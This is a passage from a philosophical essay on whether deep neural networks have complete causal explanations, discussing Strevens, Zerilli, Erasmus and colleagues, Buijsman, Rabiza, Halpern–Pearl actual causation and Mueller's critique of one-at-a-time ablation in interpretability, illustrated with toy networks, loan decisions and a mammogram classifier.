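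All 997 small terms are relevant to the exact score. If each were 0.0005, together they would add 0.4985 to it. Many other facts to be explained are more specific than the label but less specific than the exact score. The small terms are irrelevant to why the score was between 1.5 and 3.5, because it would be in that range whatever their values, but they are relevant to which whole number it was nearest to, because that could be 2 or 3 depending on their values.

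### Small factors acting together

If the small terms have a maximum magnitude of 0.01, each is far too small to outweigh the large terms by itself, but together they can change the label. If 251 of the small terms are −0.01 and the rest are zero, the score is −0.01 and the label is 0.

Now suppose that 300 of the small terms are −0.01 and the other 697 are zero. The score is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the label is 0. To find out why, a researcher sets each of the 1,000 terms to zero in turn and checks whether the label changes. Zeroing one of the small terms raises the score to −0.49 at most, so none of them appears to matter. Zeroing the 2 or the 1.5 only lowers the score. Zeroing the −1 raises it to 0.5 and changes the label to 1. The researcher would conclude that the −1 was the only cause.

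It was a cause, but it is far from a complete explanation, since the three large terms alone add up to 2.5 and would give label 1. The mistake is clear from Strevens's requirement that the outcome must follow from the explanation. The small terms did make a difference, and the researcher could have found this by zeroing them all at once, which raises the score to 2.5. But nobody can try every group of terms, because the number of groups doubles with each term added.

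Strevens's procedure avoids the researcher's mistake because its deletions accumulate. Deleting a −0.01 term leaves its value open, so it might be as high as 0.01, and the highest possible score rises by 0.02. After 25 such deletions the score could be as high as zero, and one more would allow label 1, so we would have to stop with 275 of these terms still in the explanation. Which 275 remain depends on the order of deletion.

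It would be odd if the order in which we deleted terms determined which ones were causes. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens defends a criterion from John Mackie that avoids this. A factor is a cause if it belongs to at least one set of true conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without that factor. All 300 terms pass this test. If we only want to know why the label was 0, we can replace the whole list with the weaker premise that the small terms added up to −2.5 or less.

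Weakening can go too far. "The label was 0 because the score was not above zero" is true, and the label follows from it, but it leaves out everything before the last step. To choose among candidate explanations, Strevens looks for the best balance of generality, accuracy and cohesion. Cohesion rules out grouping very different causal processes together, such as a rock shattering a bottle and a sonic boom shattering one. A review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never says how to measure these qualities or trade them off against one another.

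The objection also applies to networks, where there is no agreement on which internal processes count as similar. But it matters more for choosing the best explanation than for testing whether an explanation is sufficient, since whether a label follows from a given set of premises is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

### What people affected by a decision need

Most people refused a loan do not want an explanation that lists 275 small terms. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation meant to justify a decision often need not be exhaustive, or even faithful to how the network computes its output. He calls a system fathomable if a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, and intelligible if a person could inspect it bit by bit. He thinks deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible but only tractable,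 meaning that they consist of a closed set of computable operations. He borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this kind of transparency.

Zerilli accepts that nobody can give a complete explanation of a deep network's decisions, but denies that this matters much for his purpose. When we ask whether a judge's decision was justified, we usually want to know what the judge believed and was trying to do. A typical answer is that she gave a lenient sentence because she thought the offender was remorseful. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation is often enough for an automated decision, provided it also lets people track the system's behaviour.

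Zerilli's reply is quite different from Strevens's. Suppose a lender's network has learned to reject applicants from certain postcodes, where most applicants also have large debts. "It rejects people who owe too much" would track its decisions fairly well until someone without debts applied from one of those postcodes. This explanation leaves out the postcode, which is the factor that made the difference. Zerilli gives good reason to think that people can often manage without a complete explanation, but the short explanation is still incomplete. He also doesn't establish that a complete one is impossible. He describes the opacity of networks as "in principle", but his reason is that disentangling the effects of so many interacting inputs is *practically* impossible.

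Baron sets a higher standard by requiring true beliefs about causes, not just the feeling of having understood. He examines counterfactual explanations, a popular kind that describes how the inputs would have had to change to produce a different output. He concludes that they can provide genuine information about causes but don't reliably provide all of it.

Suppose, for example, that a lender scores applicants by subtracting their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 25, so the lender refuses them and explains that an income of 45 would have been enough. This explanation is true and identifies a cause of the refusal, but it doesn't tell the applicant that a debt of 10 would also have been enough.

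A counterfactual explanation could also mislead by including too much. The lender could also truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 45 and two more years at the same address, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that the address mattered. Baron's definition of full causal understanding rules out both errors, since it requires a person to identify all the causes and nothing else. He recommends supplementing counterfactual explanations with the interventionist approach of Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here, the lender could change one input at a time while holding the others fixed, and find that debt mattered and the address did not. With many inputs, the lender could still miss joint effects like those of the small terms, and would learn nothing about the network's internal causes.

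### Discarding a factor without examining it

The most serious objection to the reply is that it presupposes knowledge of which factors are relevant. To know that a factor is irrelevant, it seems, a researcher must already have examined it in combination with all the others. If so, she could give the short explanation only once she had the complete list and understood it, and leaving out the irrelevant factors would save no work.

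A limit on the combined effect of the discarded factors is enough to show that they cannot change the output. In the 1,000-term example, we established that the small terms could not change the label, and we did so without looking at any of their values. The limit can come from the network's design and parameters. Some networks use a function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. If the weight attached to such a unit is no larger than 0.001, its term cannot be larger than 0.001 on any input. A program can establish the limit by reading the 997 weights once, without trying the terms in combination.

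A limit can cover factors that nobody has thought of. The load on a server can change a language model's answer by changing how the computer rounds its sums. Suppose an engineer can prove that rounding never moves a particular score by more than 0.01, and the score is 2.5. Then the label does not depend on the server load or on any other factor, known or not, that acts only through rounding. This considerably weakens the worry about unknown variables but does not remove it, since a memory fault could still overwrite one of the large terms.

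Random testing is a poor substitute for a proven limit. Suppose a researcher repeatedly sets each of the 997 small terms to a random value between −0.01 and 0.01 to see whether the label ever changes. The positive and negative values mostly cancel, so their sum typically differs from zero by only about 0.18, and it would have to reach −2.5 to change the label. She would almost certainly never see that happen, however long she tried. But training might well have produced units that push in the same direction on certain inputs, so their small effects add up.

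Good limits are harder to find when a network has many layers. In the small network, if both inputs are between 0 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1. The score can never exceed 1, because b falls as a rises, but adding the separate limits for a and b gives an upper limit of 2. That limit is correct but loose, because it ignores how the two units vary together. Over many layers, loose limits can compound until they no longer rule anything out, even for irrelevant factors. A program can find tighter limits by tracking how the units depend on each other, but this takes more computing.

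### From an impossibility to a search

For a single label, a complete explanation in this sense must exist if we have the network's file and know how the machine does the arithmetic. The label follows from the full list of inputs, parameters and arithmetical details. We can delete items from this list for as long as the label still follows from those that remain. Because the list is finite, the deletions must end, leaving a set of factors that is sufficient for the label and contains nothing superfluous. Different orders of deletion may leave different sets. Finding such a set may still be impractical, since checking whether a label follows can itself require a great deal of computing.

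The reply helps less with other things we might want to explain. A parameter that makes no difference on one input may be decisive on another, so an explanation of the network's behaviour on all inputs must include every parameter that matters to any of them. An explanation of an exact score may be able to leave out hardly any factors, although a forward pass already provides the full list.

Even for a single label, the explanation may be very long. Suppose each of 1,000 terms can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, all of them are in fact 0.01, and the label is 1 if they add up to at least 9.9. The score is 10, and leaving one term unspecified could lower it by as much as 0.02, so the explanation can omit at most five terms and must include the other 995. If a real network spread its decisions this evenly over its units, a complete explanation of a label in terms of those units would be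 almost as long as a list of everything in the network. The theory of difference-making doesn't settle whether real networks work like this or more like the sum with three large terms, so researchers have to intervene on the networks to find out.

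## Whether complexity defeats explanation or only understanding

An explanation that has to list 995 out of 1,000 terms is hard to follow, and for a real network the list could run to millions. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that such a list would still be an explanation. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the thing it explains any less explainable. They hold that complexity can defeat only our understanding of the explanation.

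Erasmus and colleagues were responding to a common worry about medical AI. The most accurate networks tend to be complex. Many people assume that complex networks are less explainable, and that we cannot tell whether to trust a system we cannot explain. Together these assumptions imply that making a diagnostic system more accurate makes it harder to trust. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, and think it comes from using "explainable" to mean "understandable".

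Their argument is easiest to see with the account of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948. On this deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law of nature among its premises. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near the ball. We could replace the law about magnetic attraction with several more detailed laws that together entail it, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The argument would be longer, but it would still be an explanation because the conclusion would still follow.

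This shows only that lengthening an explanation doesn't destroy it. Erasmus and colleagues also need to show that networks have explanations at all, and they use a real medical system to do so.

### A mammogram classifier explained in four ways

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a network that assesses the density of breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design for classifying images. They trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four categories of density, and 87% of the time when choosing between "dense" and "not dense". In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94% respectively.

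A deductive-nomological explanation of one label would deduce it from every weight, connection and input value, along with the rule that an image gets the most probable class. This explanation is full in the sense that it includes every variable. For a standard ResNet-18, it would include about 11 million parameters.

Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers explanations whose premises only make an outcome probable, as when a mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises a patient's chance of breast cancer. Erasmus and colleagues apply it to a different explanandum, the classifier's accuracy, which they would explain by citing the training procedure and the images. They don't show how to get from those facts to a figure like 77%. They describe all four of their explanations as sketches, and this one is the least complete.

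The inductive-statistical account also seems to challenge the thesis, because Hempel required the premises to make the outcome highly probable, and a new premise can lower its probability. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the result would be a worse explanation but still an explanation. Hempel would have disagreed. But the problem is the content of the new premise rather than the complexity of the explanation, since one short fact can lower a probability as easily as a thousand can.

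Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires an explanation to cite the physical processes and interactions that led to an event, such as two sound waves meeting and cancelling each other. For the classifier, Erasmus and colleagues count the layers' operations on the image as processes and the signals between units as interactions. On the similar "new mechanist" account, an explanation describes, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon. Here the entities are units and layers, and the activity is signalling. An explanation could also include the circuits on the chip, but Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the network unless its classifications turned out to depend on something at a lower level. Language models' outputs sometimes do depend on something lower, since server load can affect them.

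They leave out Woodward's account, which Grimsley relies on, because they think it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying. But his account is easy to include. Woodward asks for answers to what-if questions, and we can still answer with a longer list of true structural equations every question that we could answer with a shorter one.

The thesis leaves open which weights mattered. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an old example in which someone explains why salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves and that this salt was under a magic spell. They say mentioning the spell makes the explanation worse but doesn't defeat it. By that standard, a list of 11 million weights explains a label even if most of them made no difference to it, but someone who wants all and only the relevant factors still has to find them.

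### Does the classifier unify anything?

Prasetya (2022) agrees that networks are explainable on these four accounts, but objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth. On Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. For instance, we can derive planetary orbits, the paths of cannonballs and the tides from Newton's laws. Each pattern must limit what can fill its blanks, because otherwise the bare form "if p then q; p; therefore q" would unify everything.

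Complexity counts against an explanation on this account, because a good set of patterns needs few kinds of premise. Prasetya argues that an explanation of the mammogram classifier doesn't meet this standard, because it needs an enormous number of premises about weights, from which we can derive only conclusions about breast density.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. They add that unification is a test for whole theories, and that research on networks does unify. Gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce error, appears in analyses of many different systems. ResNet-18 can both sort photographs into 1,000 categories and grade mammograms.

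Their first reply is doubtful as a reading of Kitcher, who seems to have reserved the word "explanation" for derivations in the set that unifies best. A better reply starts from Prasetya's own example. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses and positions of the planets fill blanks in a pattern, and nobody counts each planet's mass as a new pattern. We can treat weights the same way, so that a network uses a handful of patterns, such as the rule for computing a unit's activation, millions of times with different numbers. Kitcher wanted to reduce the number of *types* of fact we must accept as brute, and 11 million weights are all facts of much the same type.

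### Replacing explanation with understanding

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez rejects the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable as "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that somebody can always give a true description of what produced the output.

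One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, because many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. This does prevent anyone from working out the weights from the data alone. But verifying them is a separate problem, and someone with the network's file can do it by reading them directly.

Páez has a better objection to calling the explanation of a label "nomological". Hempel required laws to be general and excluded any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, such as a list of weights. Erasmus and colleagues could treat the weights as particular facts and the rules of calculation as the laws, though these rules are not much like laws of nature. But the label still follows from the premises, and changing a weight can change the label. So the objection weakens the case for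 using Hempel's account more than it weakens the claim that networks have explanations.

Páez would rather make understanding the goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how the greenhouse effect connects the two. For Páez, understanding a network means being able to use what one knows about it, for instance to predict its outputs or to fix it, so researchers can test whether someone understands it.

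Páez recommends surrogate models, which imitate a network in a simple form such as a short decision tree. They are not strictly true of the network, but he thinks they can be true enough for a given purpose. The evidence he cites is mixed. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), participants tried to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, counterfactual examples alone helped with neither task, while rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice. Páez uses this result against counterfactual explanations, but his own idea of understanding centers on prediction, which the rules did not improve. He also cites a study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) in which decision rules did better than counterfactuals.

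A surrogate can also predict well while getting the cause wrong, as the rule about debt did when it matched the decisions of a lender whose network used postcodes. Many users may find a rough model that usually works more useful than a true list they cannot read. That is a good reason to build surrogates, but it doesn't show that the true list explains nothing.

### Whether an explanation needs an audience

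Grimsley and colleagues argue that if a successful explanation must be one that a human can grasp, then explanation fails once a network has too many relationships for a human to track. Erasmus and colleagues argue that such networks can still be explained. They hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but also requires something of the person, such as a psychological state of grasping the explanation. So a person who doesn't understand a network may still have an explanation of it. They point out that students often explain things they do not yet understand.

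This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that an explanation must be for somebody. Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein have defended such "pragmatic" accounts, and Erasmus and colleagues expect some of their readers to prefer them. The two sides can agree on every fact about the network, including that the list of weights and inputs exists, that the label follows from it, and that no one can hold it all in mind, and still disagree about whether to call the list an explanation.

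If an explanation requires an audience, the answer depends on which audience we choose. A standard ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications on an ordinary-sized photograph. One person doing one per second without stopping would need 57 years. A thousand people working eight hours a day could finish in about two months, but each would have followed only some of the steps. It is therefore unclear whether humans could "in principle" track this calculation. A team could, but one person with an ordinary lifespan probably couldn't, even though the network is the same in both cases.

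Defining explanation without reference to an audience also creates a problem. If an explanation is simply the set of causes, everything with causes has an explanation, and we learn nothing about networks in particular from the thesis. Erasmus and colleagues recognise this. They reject the view that explanations are physical things in the world, because people who ask for explainable AI are not asking for those. They say they are concerned with the explanatory texts that scientists give. But a scientist would not normally give anyone a text consisting of 11 million weights.

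Lewis's distinction between the act of explaining and explanatory information avoids this difficulty. The human limits that Grimsley and colleagues describe restrict the act of explaining, but Erasmus and colleagues are right that adding to explanatory information doesn't destroy it.

Even with an audience requirement, concluding that a network has no explanation requires the further premise that no shorter explanation of the same output is true. In the sum with 1,000 terms, the label followed from three large terms and a limit on the rest, which anyone can understand. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For someone who gives it only positive numbers, "the output equals the input" is a shorter explanation and exactly right.

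Interpretation doesn't always produce an explanation that is both short and accurate. Researchers often train a decision tree to imitate a network, but Erasmus and colleagues report that the trees for useful networks tend to be very large, and that making them smaller makes them less accurate. Whether a short and accurate explanation exists therefore depends on the network and on what we want explained, not just on how many relationships the network contains.

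Millière and Buckner make a different objection, that the full list fails as an explanation and is not just hard to read. They want a mechanism, meaning the parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In their view, saying that a language model multiplies matrices only redescribes it.

The new mechanist sketch of the mammogram classifier is open to this complaint. It describes units that receive signals, add them up and pass them on, which is true of nearly every unit in nearly every network. It leaves out what any particular unit contributes to finding dense tissue. Those contributions follow from the equations and the images, but somebody has to work them out for any reader who can't take in all the equations at once and see their consequences. So Millière and Buckner are right about what researchers need, but their complaint depends partly on how much the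 reader can work out unaided.

### Whether "causal" is the right word

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, questions the word "causal" in "full causal explanation", arguing that machine-learning systems are mathematical objects and that, strictly speaking, they contain no causes. Researchers present and analyse these systems as functions, and explainability methods are meant to clarify those functions. A network is also a piece of software, which he takes to be an abstract specification that many computers can carry out. We can say that a computer has run a program wrongly only because the program is distinct from that run.

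Buijsman nevertheless allows interventions on networks. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a network can meet them. What-if questions therefore still have answers, but they need careful handling in mathematics because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. He adopts a theory on which we evaluate such questions by considering impossible worlds as well as possible ones.

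Mathematical dependence also lacks a direction. We explain a network's output by its input and not the other way round, but some tools start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Buijsman gets the direction from the order in which any computer running the network has to carry out its steps, since an early step can affect a later one but not the reverse. He acknowledges that this brings causation back in, because that order is the causal order of actual runs.

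Buijsman's point does not apply to a physical run of the network. Suppose a memory fault alters one of the weights on a hospital's computer, which then displays "dense" for a patient when the network as specified would have given "not dense". The fault can explain why "dense" appeared, but the mathematics cannot, because it implies a different result. Anyone who asks why this patient got this result is asking about a run, and Buijsman accepts that runs are causal processes. He uses the possibility of malfunctions to distinguish them from the network itself.

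Páez doubts that the hardware helps explain a network. He says that nobody could match the physical events on the chip to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, and that each run uses different physical elements. But engineers design chips so that particular electrical states represent particular numbers, which is why a program can read or overwrite an activation. The number can have the same effect even if it is stored in a different part of memory on each run, just as posting a letter causes it to arrive whichever van carries it.

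Buijsman's view does not support the claim that deep networks are too complex for causal explanation. If it rules out causal explanations of deep networks, it also rules them out for the four-line network and for the software in a pocket calculator. He also accepts the dependence and the interventions that Grimsley thought were unavailable. The same equations can be part of both a mathematical explanation of what the network does on all inputs and a causal explanation of why one computer produced a particular label.

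### Explanations that do not mention particular weights

Some mathematical explanations don't depend on the network's weights, and Buijsman gives an example from work on fairness. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease and that a network estimates each person's risk of being a carrier. Apart from special cases, at least one of three problems must occur. The estimates will be systematically too high or too low for one sex, the average estimate will differ between male and female non-carriers, or it will differ between male and female carriers. This is a theorem, and it explains why engineers keep running into the trade-off whatever parameters their networks have.

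Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues more broadly for non-causal explanation. Topological properties concern how things are connected or arranged, and they stay the same when those things are stretched or bent. A topological explanation has to show that what it explains would have been different if the topological property had been different.

His simplest example comes from a 2014 piece by Christopher Olah. Points on a line belong to two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on either side of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose a network has only one unit in each layer, and each unit applies a smooth function that always rises. Each unit can shift, stretch or flip the line, but it cannot change which points lie between which others. The network ends with a single cut-off, which cannot put the middle of the line on one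 side and both ends on the other. The network therefore cannot separate the two classes, whatever its weights and however many layers it has.

In a layer with two units, one can respond to values above −1/2 and the other to values above 1/2. A point belongs to class A if only the first unit responds.

This explains the failure of every network of that shape, including very deep ones, and a person can follow it in a minute. So explaining what a network does doesn't always require tracking its weights. Rabiza goes too far, though, when he says that with two or more hidden units the network *would* classify the points accurately. A second unit makes success possible, but training might still produce bad weights. To explain why a particular network succeeded, we would have to mention its weights.

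The evidence from larger networks is weaker, and Rabiza admits that many of the studies he discusses show only correlations. In one, Stier and Granitzer (2019) generated 10,000 network designs and found that accuracy at classifying images correlated with how much certain path lengths varied within the network, but something else about those designs might have produced both.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) came closer to showing dependence. They studied filters, the small patterns of weights that a network slides across an image, and found that those in the first layer tended to form a loop of edge detectors at different angles. They then trained networks on handwritten digits. They fixed the first layer to an ideal loop in some networks and to random filters in others, and let the other networks learn freely. The networks with the ideal loop did best on photographs of house numbers. They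 did not test what happens when a network loses a loop it has already learned. Because their experiment was also an intervention, it is natural to read the result causally, with a pattern of weights as the cause. Rabiza accepts that some explanations are both causal and topological.

These results explain why networks of a certain kind fail, or why some do better than others on new data. They don't explain why a network classified one patient's mammogram as "dense", but they are compatible with a causal account of that output. Similarly, the layout of Königsberg's bridges explains why no walker could cross each one exactly once, while the route a particular walker took explains why that walker got stuck on the north bank with one bridge left to cross.

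## Causes whose removal leaves the output unchanged

One remaining objection to causal explanation is that researchers often change part of a network without changing its output. On Woodward's theory, an explanation has to show dependence, and an output that stays the same when a part is removed doesn't seem to depend on that part. If this were true of every part, there would be no causes to cite.

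The small network with units a and b shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Its equations are a = max(0, x1) and b = max(0, x2 − a). Its score is a + b, and its label is 1 if the score is at least 0.5. The table gives the results of three ablations on the input (1, 1).

| Intervention | a | b | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
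| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a changes neither the label nor the score, because b rises from 0 to 1 and replaces it. No activation of a would change the label, since b always makes up the shortfall. But in the actual run, the whole score came from a, and if we stop b from rising, removing a changes the label to 0. So a caused the label, and b was a backup that a kept at 0, which philosophers call preemption.

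In symmetric overdetermination, two causes both contribute to an output and each is sufficient for it. For example, a network might add two inputs, each 0 or 1, and give label 1 if the resulting score is at least 0.5. On the input (1, 1), the score is 2. Setting either input to 0 lowers the score to 1 but leaves the label the same, and only setting both to 0 changes the label. A researcher could detect both contributions by watching the score as she removes each input in turn. Watching the score wouldn't help with the preemption in the first network, because the backup restores the score exactly.

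### Dependence under a contingency

Under the simplest test for a cause, which courts also use, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore does not count as a cause under the test, though most people would say that she broke the bottle. The small network has the same structure, with x1 and x2 as the two throws and a and b as the two hits.

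In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed looking for dependence under a *contingency*, a situation in which we hold some other variables at chosen values. They revised their definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. His modified definition applies to a model M, which is a set of structural equations, in circumstances u, which for a network are whatever supplied the input. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

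- X has the value x, and φ occurs.
- For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller set of its variables would meet the first two conditions.

The formula means that φ would not occur if we set X to x′ while holding the variables in W at w. X can be one variable or several, and W can be empty, which gives the simple "but for" test. Without the last condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

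To show that a = 1 caused label 1, we let W contain only b. With b held at its actual value of 0, setting a to 0 changes the label. Holding b at 0 also shows that x1 = 1 was a cause. No choice of W does the same for x2, because the score is at least 1 as long as a is 1. So x2 = 1 was not a cause of the label, just as Billy's throw did not break the bottle.

The original definition also allows W to take values that it did not actually have. Setting x2 to 0 disables the backup and shows that a was a cause. Without a further condition, however, the definition would count too many variables as causes, including x2, because the label depends on x2 when x1 is set to 0. Halpern and Pearl therefore also required that φ occur under the contingency when X is put back to its actual value, even if any of the variables outside W are put back to theirs. With x1 at 0 and x2 at 1, putting b back to 0 gives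 label 0, so x2 does not meet this condition.

The original definition's safeguard was too weak. Suppose a prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 revision rules this out by requiring the death to occur even if we make only some of those changes. The modified definition avoids the problem because B did not in fact shoot.

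The original and modified definitions give the same results for preemption but different results for overdetermination. In the network that adds its inputs, the label depends on x1 when x2 is set to 0, so x1 = 1 is a cause under the original definition, as is x2 = 1. The modified definition does not allow x2 to be set to 0 for this test, because x2 was actually 1. The cause is therefore the pair, and each input is only "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that the things we ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. The difference matters little here, because both definitions count each input as at least part of a cause.

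### Degrees of responsibility

Contingencies also let us grade causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility of X = x as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on X. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

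In the small network, a has a responsibility of 1, because holding b at its actual value of 0 does not count as a change. But Chockler and Halpern note that we might refuse to consider a situation where b stays at 0 while a is 0 and x2 is 1. Under those conditions b's equation would make it 1, just as Billy's accurate throw would hit a bottle that was still standing. We would then have to set x2 to 0 instead, and that one change lowers a's responsibility to 1/2.

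| On the input (1, 1) | x1 = 1 in the adding network | a = 1 in the small network | x2 = 1 in the small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does removing it alone change the label? | No | No | No |
| Original definition | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified definition | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1, or 1/2 on the stricter rule | 0 |

We can apply the same measure to the sum of 1,000 terms in which 300 terms of −0.01, together with 2, −1 and 1.5, gave a score of −0.5 and label 0. Suppose each term can only keep its value or become zero. Zeroing the −1 changes the label, so its responsibility is 1. Zeroing one of the small terms changes the label only if we first zero 50 others, which brings the score to exactly 0, so its responsibility is 1/51. Yet the small terms together lowered the score by 3, while the −1 lowered it by only 1. Responsibility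 ranks single factors and can poorly reflect the combined effect of a group.

### Causes that one-at-a-time tests miss

Researchers commonly look for causes inside a network by changing one part at a time and measuring the effect on the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method misses causes in predictable ways. Suppose two units feed a third whose activation cannot exceed 1. Either alone would raise it to 0.95, and together they raise it to 0.99. Removing either one lowers it by only 0.04, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.05 will discard both. Mueller points out that such cut-offs are common, and that they turn a graded measure of influence back into a yes-or-no one.

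It is unclear how often removing a cause leaves a network's output unchanged. Redundancy is common in trained networks, and engineers can often delete many weights with little loss of performance. But Mueller acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several parts usually add up, so each part has a measurable effect of its own.

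There was better evidence of preemption, since later parts of a trained model sometimes compensate for a missing earlier part, which researchers call self-repair. According to Mueller, a simple ablation will find the preempting part but miss the backup until the preempting part is removed. This is true if the backup replaces only some of the missing contribution. In the small network, the backup replaces all of it, so testing one unit at a time on the input (1, 1) would find neither a nor b.

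Nobody can test every combination of parts in a large model. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set of parts by repeatedly adding the one with the largest effect. In the small network, two steps would be enough, because once we remove either unit, removing the other changes the label. He also recommends using varied inputs. On (1, 0), the backup cannot compensate, so removing unit a alone changes the label.

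He also suggests injecting high activations into inactive parts, in addition to ablating active ones. On the input (0, 0), setting either a or b to 1 produces label 1. The test therefore finds both units, but it shows only that each can produce the label, not which of them did so on (1, 1), where b was idle.

Mueller argues that missing a few causes is a problem even for a workable method, because the omissions would not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these methods would keep overlooking the same kinds. That seems right, and it matters most to anyone who wants a full explanation. Mueller proposes building small networks with deliberate overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can check which methods recover the known causes.

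### Chains of dependence that do not carry through

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. The label can depend on b, and b on a, without the label depending on a. Suppose a cannot be negative, b = 1 + a, and the label is 1 if b is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Changing a changes b, and setting b to 0 changes the label to 0. But changing a never changes the label, because b is at least 1 for every allowed value of a.

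Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but it would be odd to say that he survived because of the boulder. The boulder's two effects cancel out, since it both creates the danger and prompts the escape. In the network with b = 1 + a, no effects cancel out, but a cannot change b enough to change the output.

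Dependence is transitive if b lies on every path from a to the outcome and a can produce every value that b can take. Mueller takes these conditions, among others, from Halpern. The chain with b = 1 + a meets the first but fails the second, since only an outside intervention can set b to 0. Mueller expects single units in real networks to fail such conditions routinely. Each activation depends on many other units, and the number of paths from a unit to the output multiplies with every layer in between.

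Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a set of parts that they claim produces it. If they keep only parts whose removal changes the output, the circuit may omit the steps by which the network built up something important. Mueller found a case in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had traced how it continues a numbered list, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no other part of the circuit led into it.

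Mueller then used the same method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's choice of next word. This time the circuit included features for particular numbers, which fed features for runs of numbers, which fed features for increasing runs. It also included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts he used. He labelled the features by hand, and the example covers one feature in one small model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

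He recommends keeping at least some parts that affect other parts but not the output, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about that one link. Keeping all such parts would make the circuit too large to read. Which ones to keep again depends on what is being explained. In the network with b = 1 + a, the exact value of a helps explain why b was 2 but is irrelevant to the label.

### Pixels as causes

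Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* applies Halpern's definitions to image classifiers, with the pixels of an image and its label as the variables. Roughly, an explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that would produce the label in every image under consideration, and at least one of those values must belong to an actual cause. The images under consideration might be the original photograph and every version of it with some areas covered.

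The label "cat" on a photograph may have several explanations. The ears and nose might be enough to produce it, as might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Covering the ears would leave the label unchanged, but only because the network had other sufficient evidence. Chockler and Halpern criticise a rival definition from Mothilal and colleagues, under which the only explanation would be all of these areas together. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, an overdetermined label has more explanations than usual.

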